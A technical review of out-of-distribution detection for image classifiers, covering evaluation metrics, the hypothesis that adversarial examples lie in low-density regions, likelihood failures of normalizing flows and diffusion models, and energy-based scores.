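# Out-of-distribution detection and the claim that adversarial inputs lie in unexplored regions

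## What it means to flag an unfamiliar input, and the claim about adversarial ones

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that differ from its training data. Most classifiers must assign every input to one of the classes they were trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that knows only cats and dogs and receives a picture of an airplane. It has to label the picture "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with high confidence. A detector running alongside the classifier flags the airplane so that a person or a more cautious program can take over. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to 2017 and gives the self-driving car as a typical use. The car should hand control to the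 driver when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training data.

Adversarial examples are inputs altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets them wrong while their true label stays the same. A long-standing hypothesis is that they lie in regions with little or no training data. If so, a good enough measure of unfamiliarity should also detect them.

### Scores, thresholds and kinds of shift

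The training distribution is the probability distribution over possible inputs from which the training examples are drawn. Test inputs from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector computes a detection score s(x) for each test input x and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. In this report a high score means abnormal, though some papers use the opposite convention. Someone has to choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more OOD inputs but also flags more ID inputs by mistake.

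Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a simple detector that flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low. The classifier computes a raw number z_k, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing exp(z_k) by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. These probabilities are misleading if taken literally. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The top probability still works as a score to a degree, because real digits tend to receive higher values than noise does. Later detectors use other quantities, such as the energy score (also computed from the logits), distances between a network's internal activations, or a separate model's estimate of how probable the input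 is.

An input can be unfamiliar in two ways. Under semantic shift, it belongs to a new class, like the airplane above. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, so the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation of labels to inputs, P(Y|X), does not. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two independent axes and illustrates them with driving. A system trained without bicycles faces a semantic shift when it encounters one, and a system trained by day faces a covariate shift when used at night.

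Evaluations differ on whether a detector should flag covariate shift. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has one variant with corrupted images (ImageNet-C) and another with drawings and other renditions of the same objects (ImageNet-R). *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts both variants as OOD, so a detector scores well there by flagging them. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) includes an evaluation that counts them as in-distribution, so the detector should not flag them. Adversarial examples raise the same question, since Yang and colleagues list them under covariate shift because an altered image of a cat still shows a cat. A detector built and tuned to flag new classes won't necessarily flag adversarial examples.

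### What the performance figures mean

The usual summary of a detector's performance is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more abnormal score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, though many papers print these as 50 and 100.

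A working detector has a single threshold, so papers usually also report FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of normal inputs through. Lower is better. By convention, normal inputs are the positive class, as *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) states, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector lets through.

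Neither figure depends on how common the unwanted inputs are, which matters a great deal in practice. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are malicious, and the detector accepts 95% of the normal inputs and catches 9 of the malicious ones, giving an FPR95 of 10%. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 normal inputs, or about 500, so only 9 of its roughly 509 flags (1.8%) are correct. A reviewer would go through about 55 normal inputs for every malicious one. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag no more than 9 normal inputs, under 0.1% of them, while still catching the same 9 malicious ones. A high AUROC doesn't rule out this problem, since a detector with the error rates in this example could have an AUROC as high as 0.995.

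Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned that AUROC is not ideal when the two classes have very different base rates. In their own tests, they used the top softmax probability to find digits a classifier had misread, and the AUROC was 97%. But only 1.7% of the digits in the test set were misread, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of flags that are right, was 48%.

OOD inputs are also harder to detect when they resemble the training data. Researchers call inputs near-OOD if they resemble it closely (other animals, for the cat and dog classifier) and far-OOD if they hardly resemble it. Hendrycks and Gimpel already saw the difference in text. For a grammatical tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal, the AUROC was 80% on tweets and 61% on weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose. The gap was still wide ten years later. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution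 Detection* (2026) reports that one ImageNet detector reaches an AUROC of 98.0% and an FPR95 of 9.5% on iNaturalist, a far-OOD set of nature photographs. On the near-OOD set NINCO, the same detector's AUROC is 85.4%, and more than half of the OOD images are accepted as in-distribution. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compared 21 detectors across 56 models, also found near-OOD the hardest category.

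### Density, the data manifold and small changes

An input is rare, in a precise sense, when it has low density under a distribution. The density p(x) at a point x is the probability that a sample falls in a tiny region around x, divided by the region's volume. Li and colleagues point out that low density is not the same as being OOD. An unusual input from the training distribution can have low density even though the distribution has not shifted, and an input from another source can fall where the training distribution is dense. A density score measures only rarity, and people who use it to detect OOD inputs hope that rare inputs are the ones from another source.

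Most of the space of possible images contains almost no natural data. Choosing pixels at random gives static and practically never a face. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes the usual assumption that natural data lie on or near surfaces, called data manifolds, of far lower dimension than the input space. Moving along the surface for the digit 4 slants or shifts the 4, and moving to another surface may change the digit. An on-manifold change keeps the input on such a surface, while an off-manifold change moves it off. If the data do lie close to the surface, even a short step away from it sharply lowers the data density.

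Adversarial examples are constructed to be close to the inputs they are made from. In the standard definition, the attacker starts from an input x that the classifier f labels correctly and looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) is wrong. No formula can verify that the true label stays the same, so researchers require the norm ‖δ‖ to be at most some ε and assume that changes this small preserve the label. Under the max norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. The Euclidean norm limits the length of the whole change, and a third choice limits the number of altered pixels.

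Very small pixel changes are enough to fool a classifier. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an ImageNet classifier's answer with a max-norm change of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes of at most 0.25 per pixel led one network to misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%, though people can still read them easily. Measured by pixel distance, these inputs are about as close to the training data as an abnormal input can be. Much of the argument depends on the separate question of whether they also lie in regions where the data density is high.

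### Attackers who know about the detector

In many tests of detectors on adversarial examples, the experimenter attacks only the classifier, then measures how well the detector separates the altered inputs from clean ones. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the classifier's error L(f(x + δ), y) within the cap, where y is the true label. This objective does not include keeping the detection score low, so the altered inputs may stand out only because the attacker did not try to evade the detector.

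An attacker who knows the detector can mount an adaptive attack by changing the objective to L(f(x + δ), y) − λ·s(x + δ), where λ sets the weight given to looking normal. If the score is a smooth function of the input, as it is for most detectors built on neural networks, the gradient methods that fool the classifier will work on the combined objective too. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe a related attack on the detector alone, which follows the gradient of the OOD score to make a foreign input look normal or a normal one look foreign.

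An AUROC is an average over random inputs, but an attacker does not pick inputs at random. To stop an adaptive attack, the detector must flag every misclassified point within the cap around x, while the attacker needs to find only one that passes. A high AUROC against an attacker who ignores the detector therefore shows that one method of attack leaves a detectable trace, but it is weak evidence of security. In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) judged that most proposed defences gave a false sense of security because they assumed an attacker unaware of the defence. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) similarly concluded in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* that many approaches had already proved ineffective against adaptive attackers.

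### The unexplored-subspace view and its three claims

The idea that links adversarial examples to OOD detection can be called the unexplored-subspace view. According to this view, adversarial inputs exploit directions or regions of the input space that training data rarely or never reached. People often state it as a single claim, but it contains three.

The location claim is that adversarial inputs have low density under the training distribution. The cause claim is that models fail on these inputs because training did not constrain the models' behaviour in low-density regions. The detection claim is that a rarity score can therefore detect adversarial inputs.

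The claims about location, cause and detection can each be true without the others, so each needs its own test. Adversarial inputs might lie in low-density regions while models fail on them for some other reason, such as an alteration that adds a pattern associated with the wrong class in the training data. Training might also leave a model unconstrained at points of ordinary density, since any finite dataset has gaps. In that case the claim about cause would hold even though the claim about location is false. Even if the location claim is correct, detection can fail, either because nobody can estimate density well enough in thousands of dimensions or because an adaptive attacker finds points where the estimate is wrong. A detector might also succeed when the location claim is false, by recognizing patterns specific to a particular attack.

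### From pockets to tilted boundaries

The claim that adversarial inputs lie in unexplored regions is as old as the term "adversarial example". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and found one for every sample they tried. Random changes were far less harmful. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

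They suggested that adversarial inputs occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, which a test set would almost never contain, and that these pockets lie close to virtually every ordinary input, much as rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such inputs occur. One of their own findings is hard to reconcile with it. Adversarial digits made for one network, with the changes enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, also fooled a network trained on entirely different digit images 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. If the pockets were accidents of one network's training, it is hard to see why another network would share them.

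Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial inputs lie in broad regions rather than pockets. Their argument starts from a linear model, which computes a weighted sum w·x of its inputs. If every input changes by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per input, the sum grows by more than 10, although no single pixel has visibly changed. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. The effect depends on the direction of the change, and a direction that works for one image or network will often work for others.

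Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a different cause from Szegedy and colleagues, but they still placed adversarial inputs in low-probability regions. They compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data but exposed at points of low probability. They tested a network of radial basis functions, units that respond only near stored centres. It misread 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with an average of 60.6% on clean digits. Low confidence far from the data could therefore flag the adversarial inputs, at least under a one-step attack that did not try to keep confidence high, though such networks generalise poorly. However, a classifier based on a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, misread 97.5% of adversarial digits, so learning the distribution did not by itself protect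 the classifier.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the linear argument. They argued that as the number of pixels grows, the change in the weighted sum grows, but the sum itself grows in proportion. When they enlarged digit images from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier were just as visible as before. They also built two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In both classes the left half is noise, while the right half is black in one and white in the other. Crossing the classifier's boundary requires repainting the right half, which also changes the true class. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) added evidence against the linear account by finding that images and their adversarial versions lie on different linear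 pieces of a network, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

Tanay and Griffin's own proposal is the closest precursor of the unexplored-subspace view. The data can be pictured as a sheet of paper, wide in some directions and very thin in one. Training determines where the boundary between two classes crosses the sheet, but the angle of the crossing affects hardly any training examples. The boundary can therefore tilt until it lies almost flat against the sheet, and a small step off the sheet then crosses it. In their analysis of linear classifiers, if the data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in the thin one, tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. Accuracy stays about the same, but adversarial examples become far stronger. Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt to overfitting and found that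 heavier regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) reduced it.

In this picture, all three claims hold. The standard deviation along the thin direction is 0.001, so a step of 0.05 is tiny compared with the width of the sheet but 50 standard deviations from normal. Any reasonable density estimate would flag it. But the picture assumes a flat boundary and a flat sheet, and evidence from real images supports it less well. Serban and colleagues cite an experiment by Izmailov and others, who removed the lowest-variance features from a classifier's inputs. If tilt along those features were the main problem, robustness should have risen sharply, but it barely improved.

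By then a number of groups had built detectors on the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. Serban and colleagues concluded in 2018 that none of this work had provided sufficient evidence for the assumption, and they still found no such evidence in their larger survey of 2020. The assumption is therefore unproved, though it has not been shown to be false. It is hard to test directly because nobody knows the true density or manifold of natural photographs. Researchers have to rely on a model's estimate of the density or construct artificial data for which they know the answer.

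## An image model that finds house numbers likelier than its own training data

The most direct way to find rare inputs is to train a model of the data's density and flag inputs where that density is low. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994, and by the late 2010s neural networks could estimate a density for small colour photographs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), using images that no attacker had altered. Their model, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than its own training images.

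### How a normalizing flow computes a density

Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible function f, built from neural networks, that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same length. Its designers fix a simple distribution for z, usually a standard Gaussian, whose density p_Z has a known formula. The density of the image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

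log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The matrix ∂f/∂x contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands volume near x. For example, in one dimension, suppose z = f(x) = 2x and z is a standard Gaussian. The x values lie twice as close together as the z values, so the density at each x is twice the density at the corresponding z, and the second term adds log 2.

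General determinants are slow to compute for an image with thousands of values, so flows use layers whose determinants are quick to compute. A coupling layer splits the vector into two halves and copies one half unchanged. It also feeds that half to a network that computes a scale and a shift for each number in the other half. The layer is easy to invert because the copied half is enough to recompute the scales and shifts. Its log-determinant is the sum of the log scales. Training adjusts the networks to raise the average log p(x) over the training images. Sampling z and running the flow backwards generates a new image.

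Researchers call p(x) the likelihood of the image and usually report it in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood.

### The experiment

CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as dogs, horses and trucks, at 32 by 32 pixels. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs at the same size. The flow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images, 3.464 on unseen CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on SVHN. The last two figures differ by 1.075 bits per dimension, which over the 3,072 dimensions of an image adds up to about 3,300 bits. A typical house number therefore has about 10^994 times the density of a typical unseen CIFAR-10 photograph. Nearly the whole SVHN distribution had higher likelihoods, so a few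 odd images did not cause the gap.

Other pairs of datasets gave the same result. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, averaged 2.958 bits on unseen clothing and 1.833 on handwritten digits from MNIST. A flow trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces, and one trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) than to ImageNet.

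The problem did not occur in the reverse direction. A flow trained on SVHN gave low likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs, and a flow trained on digits gave low likelihoods to images of clothing. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) measured the asymmetry with their own flows in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. Using low likelihood as the OOD score, they got an AUROC of 0.063 for SVHN when the flow had learned CIFAR-10, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.987 for CIFAR-10 when the flow had learned SVHN.

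Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, behaved the same way, as did a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image in a short code and decodes it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows changed almost nothing. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. When they split the likelihood into its two terms, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be, but the volume term more than made up for it. However, SVHN still had the higher likelihood in a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image.

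They explained the result by SVHN's lower contrast. They approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around the average image, which is roughly the same for both datasets. For the constant-volume flow, the dataset whose pixels vary less then gets the higher average likelihood, whatever the network's weights are. Summed over pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. If this explanation is right, pulling pixel values towards mid-grey should also raise an image's likelihood, and it did for both datasets. A uniform grey image, the extreme case, took only 0.589 bits per dimension, compared with 15.773 for random noise (fewer bits mean higher likelihood). They acknowledged that the approximation is crude, and the formula covers only the constant-volume flow.

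### High density where no samples fall

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it assigns them a high density. Both can be true because the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume.

In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so the centre is the densest point. A sample has 3,072 independent coordinates whose squares average 1, so its distance from the centre is close to √3,072, or about 55. The standard deviation of this distance is about 0.7, and practically every sample lies between 52 and 59 units out. The density at the typical distance is about 10^667 times lower than at the centre, but samples still fall there because the volume available at distance r grows as r^3,071. The chance of a sample landing within half that distance of the centre is below 1 in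 10^424. If the centre stands for a uniform grey image, that image has the highest density of all, but a sample will almost certainly never look like it.

Information theorists call the region where samples fall the typical set. A follow-up by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. Their test averages −log p(x) over a batch of images and flags the batch if the result differs from the training average by more than a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that about 99% of batches repeatedly drawn from held-out normal images pass.

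With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. It failed when the likelihoods overlapped, flagging only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at 150 images per batch. With a flow trained on celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than the average for unseen faces was, so no threshold could have separated them. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried measuring how far z lies from the shell at radius 55, but this detected only 19% of SVHN batches of ten.

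Needing batches is a serious restriction, because all the images in a batch have to come from the same source, and an attacker may send only one image. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tried a two-sided test on single images in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test's AUROC was 0.845 for SVHN, but 0.576 for CIFAR-100 and 0.458 for faces.

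### Correcting for simple images

Serrà and colleagues thought the likelihoods mostly reflected how simple an image is. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at every step. They also measured complexity by the size of the losslessly compressed file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood across many datasets was −0.9 or stronger. File size alone, with large files counted as abnormal, had an AUROC of 0.077 on SVHN, about as bad as the flow's likelihood at 0.083.

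Their repair subtracts the file size L(x), also in bits per dimension, from the number of bits the model needs:

S(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here d is the number of dimensions. An image is suspicious if a general-purpose compressor compresses it better than the model does. The AUROC for SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100, which is much closer to the training data, it was 0.736 with a flow and 0.535 with a version of PixelCNN. The choice of compressor also matters a lot. For a flow trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with the FLIF compressor and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

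A related fix uses a second trained model in place of the compressor. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes the problem to background pixels. Digits have large black backgrounds, which are easy to predict and dominate the likelihood. The method trains a background model on randomly perturbed copies of the training images and scores each input by log p(x) − log p_b(x), where p_b is the background model's density. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the idea by splitting each density into a background factor and a foreground factor. If both models capture the background equally well, the background factors cancel and the score depends only on the foreground. For a PixelCNN trained on clothing and tested on digits, the method raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996.

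The improvement depends on the background model making the same mistake as the main one. *Resultant* (2024) measures how well a score separates normal data from OOD data by the difference between its averages on the two. By this measure, the paper derives that the gain over plain likelihood equals the background model's average log-likelihood on OOD data minus its average on normal data. The correction therefore does harm if the background model's average is lower on OOD data than on normal data.

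*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) treats the compressor and the background model as versions of one method. Each compares two distributions, the training distribution and a stand-in for where outliers come from. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, gave a reason why such comparisons help. When data come from a distribution Q, the average log-likelihood under a model P_θ is

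E[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits Q, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which is low when the data are simple and predictable. A simple dataset can therefore have a high likelihood under a model that fits it badly. Subtracting a second model's log-likelihood cancels the entropy on average.

A flow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on SVHN needed 2.057 bits per dimension on unseen house numbers, so their entropy can hardly be higher than that. The CIFAR-10 flow needed 2.389 bits, so by this rough estimate at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,000 bits per image, must come from poor fit. The CIFAR-10 flow is therefore a poor model of house numbers, but it still gives them a high likelihood because their entropy is low.

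Entropy may not fully explain why the house numbers get higher likelihoods. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem noted that if no image could belong to both datasets and the model were perfect, the KL term would be infinite and the house numbers would have a density of zero. Real models give them a nonzero density, so model error is probably part of the cause.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, suggested that bad fit arises partly because real data form clusters, such as trousers and sneakers. A flow has to stretch a single Gaussian over all of them, which leaves high density in the gaps. On artificial data with two clusters, points in the gap had an average log-density of −4.87, close to the −3.25 of normal points. Giving the flow a two-peaked distribution for z lowered the average in the gap to −40.11. The same change lowered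 the likelihood of digits under a flow trained on trousers and sneakers. However, a flow trained on just one of these classes, with a single Gaussian, still assigned the digits too high a likelihood, so clusters cannot be the whole cause. Kamoi and Kobayashi used only small subsets of the image data, because the full datasets would have needed many more peaks.

### Thin regions with little probability

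Kamkari and colleagues explained the paradox by the shape of the region around an image. They based their explanation on local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which a point can move and stay among the data. It is 2 on a sheet and 1 on a thread. A thread has less volume than a sheet of the same thickness, so its probability density can be very high while its total probability stays negligible.

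They illustrated this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. One is a sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The other is a thread, with σ in one direction and ε in two, and it holds only a small share δ of the probability. The density is higher at the middle of the thread than at the middle of the sheet whenever ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the thread is ten times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in a thousand comes from it. In this account, house numbers correspond to the thread and CIFAR-10 photographs to the sheet. The account also explains the asymmetry, because a model cannot give high density to data of higher dimension than its training set without also giving them non-negligible probability, and then it would generate them.

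For a flow, the detector estimates the dimension at x by using the derivatives of the inverse flow to count the independent directions in which a small change in z noticeably changes the image. It flags an image if the likelihood is low, or if the likelihood is high and the dimension is low. Kamkari and colleagues compared this detector with the earlier repairs on the same flows. Each column in the table lists the training set first and the OOD set second.

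| AUROC | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CelebA | Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.073 | 0.987 |
| Complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.939 | 0.771 |
| Ratio to a background model | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Likelihood and dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.951 | 0.987 |

The last column shows the easy direction, where likelihood alone works and both older repairs make detection considerably worse. Researchers had often left such cases out of their comparisons. The ratio method also does far worse here than in the paper that introduced it, which used a PixelCNN.

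The AUROC figures for likelihood and dimension somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they assume the best pair of thresholds at every false-alarm rate, and someone without OOD examples could not choose that pair. Even so, 0.655 on faces is weak. But the geometric account has one advantage over explanations based only on bad fit. The flow trained on clothing assigned lower likelihoods to images it had generated itself than to digits. Those images come from the model's own distribution, so a mismatch between the model and the real data cannot explain this result.

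### Detectors built on diffusion models

Diffusion models, which have largely replaced flows for generating images, learn to remove noise that has been added to training images at many different strengths. They also yield a likelihood, and it has the same flaw. In the tests by Kamkari and colleagues, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.064 on SVHN. Reconstruction works better: add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. A model that knows only CIFAR-10 should restore other images less faithfully. The AUROC on SVHN was 0.876, though this method relied on a separate pretrained network to compare the images. Adding the dimension test to the diffusion model's likelihood gave 0.944. (Other researchers use the same noising and denoising to clean attacked images before classifying them.)

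Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extended the reconstruction approach to use many measurements. Their detector, DISC, compares noisy and denoised versions of the image at several noise levels. It measures differences in pixels, local structure, texture, frequency content and the features of a pretrained network. A standard anomaly detector, fitted only to normal images, then looks for unusual combinations of these measurements. With ImageNet as the training set, DISC's average AUROC over five OOD sets was 0.740, compared with 0.653 for the best of ten classifier-based detectors. With CIFAR-10, it was 0.826, slightly below the best classifier-based detector at 0.842. DISC is also slower because it runs the diffusion model at every noise level.

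The five OOD sets for CIFAR-10 included images altered by a one-step adversarial attack. Three existing detectors that Jaziri and colleagues examined scored these images closer to normal photographs than they scored butterflies or handwritten digits. An adversarial image can evidently score as less unusual than a harmless picture of something new.

They also proved a limit on any detector that reduces an image to one number. If different images share a score, shifting probability among them produces a different distribution in which each score occurs just as often, so no threshold on the score can distinguish it from the original. The proof shows that such distributions exist, but natural data or attacks need not follow them. The same reasoning applies to a fixed list of measurements like DISC's whenever different images match on every measurement, so adding measurements reduces the problem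 but doesn't eliminate it.

### Why a perfect density would not be enough

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argued that the problem these repairs address would remain even if a model learned the true density exactly, because a density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Re-describing each input with an invertible function f divides the density at each point by the factor by which f stretches volume there.

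Suppose the brightness x of a pixel is uniform between 0 and 1, so every value is equally likely. Recording z = x² instead preserves the information, since x = √z. But the density of z is 1/(2x), which is 5 for a pixel of brightness 0.1 and about 0.56 for one of brightness 0.9. Although the pictures haven't changed, the brighter pixel now looks nine times rarer than the darker one when judged by density.

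Le Lan and Dinh proved that a change of coordinates can alter densities almost without limit. If the true density p(x) is positive everywhere and s(x) is any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density at each point x equal s(x). Stretching one coordinate by the factor p(x)/s(x) is enough. A change of coordinates can therefore make any chosen set of ordinary inputs look like the rarest. A second theorem covers changes that keep the overall distribution the same, for example a standard Gaussian. Some of these changes still swap the densities of a chosen normal point and a chosen outlier, which also undermines the typicality test.

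Their example uses ordinary pixel coordinates, with no contrived transformation. Nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, spread evenly over a cube of colours with sides of 10 units. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and the white pixels all fall in a cube with sides of 1 unit. The black cube has 1,000 times the volume of the white one, so black and white pixels have the same density. A perfect density model therefore would not flag the white pixels as unusual, although a person would call them the anomalies.

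The strongest theorems assume that the density is positive everywhere. If normal data never occur in some region, the density there is zero in any coordinates. Kamkari and colleagues find it very plausible that no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Le Lan and Dinh had earlier urged scepticism about complete separation, because even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere. Practitioners rarely choose coordinates to mislead a detector, but camera settings and resizing still determine the coordinates, and nobody chose those to make density match what people consider unusual.

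A ratio of two densities is the same in any coordinates, because the stretching factor cancels. Ordinary density scoring can be seen as such a ratio, where the second density, called the background, is uniform over pixel values. Choosing a background amounts to guessing where anomalies come from. The probability of a whole region is also the same in any coordinates, but someone has to choose the regions.

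### Rare by which measure?

The claim that adversarial inputs have low density under the training distribution is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the density is measured against. The CIFAR-10 flow assigns house numbers high density in pixel space, but they count as rare once local dimension is also considered. Whether an adversarial image counts as rare might also depend on the measure. Some detectors estimate density in a classifier's internal features, where an image that is ordinary in pixel space can be isolated, or the reverse.

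The effect of image simplicity on likelihood can also give misleading support to the claim that adversarial inputs lie in unexplored regions. Adversarial changes usually add a fine pattern that makes an image harder to compress, so a flow would probably give the altered image a lower likelihood. Random noise of the same size would have a similar effect, yet it rarely fools a classifier. A drop in likelihood therefore supports the claim only if it is larger than the drop such noise causes.

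## The energy score: reading familiarity from a classifier's outputs

A detector can reuse an existing classifier instead of training a density model, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did with the top softmax probability. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The top probability therefore omits any information about familiarity that the overall level of the logits may carry. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score that includes this information.

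### From logits to energy

For a classifier with logits f_1(x) to f_K(x), the energy of an input x is

E(x) = −T log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)/T)

The temperature T controls how much the smaller logits contribute. Liu and colleagues tried values up to 1,000 and found that large ones separated familiar from unfamiliar images less well, so they set T to 1. The energy then lies between −f_max − log K and −f_max, where f_max is the largest logit and K is the number of classes. With ten classes, log K is only 2.3, so the energy is close to −f_max. The detector flags an image as unfamiliar if its energy is above a threshold.

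Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one image the logits (12, 2, 2) and another the logits (6, −4, −4). In both cases the first logit exceeds the others by 10, so the softmax probabilities are identical, with 99.99% for the first class. But the energies are about −12 and −6. A softmax detector therefore gives both images the same score, while an energy detector rates the image with the smaller logits as less familiar.

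Liu and colleagues give a real pair with the same pattern. Their CIFAR-10 classifier assigned a top probability of 1.0 to one of its own test images and 0.99 to a house number from SVHN. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They also derived how the two scores are related:

log max_k p(k|x) = E(x) + f_max(x)

Familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, so the two terms partly cancel in the softmax score.

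The link to density comes from treating the classifier as an energy-based model, which defines a probability density by assigning an energy to every input. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed that the logits are enough to write such a model down. They define the joint density of an image x and a label y as p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x))/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing this by its sum over all labels gives back the usual softmax, because Z cancels. The sum itself is the density of the image alone:

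p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z, so −log p(x) = E(x) + log Z

Nobody can compute Z, which is an integral over all possible images. But it is the same for every image, so ranking images by energy is the same as ranking them by this density. In the example above, the image with energy −12 would have about 400 (e⁶) times the density of the other.

### Why the energy need not match the data's density

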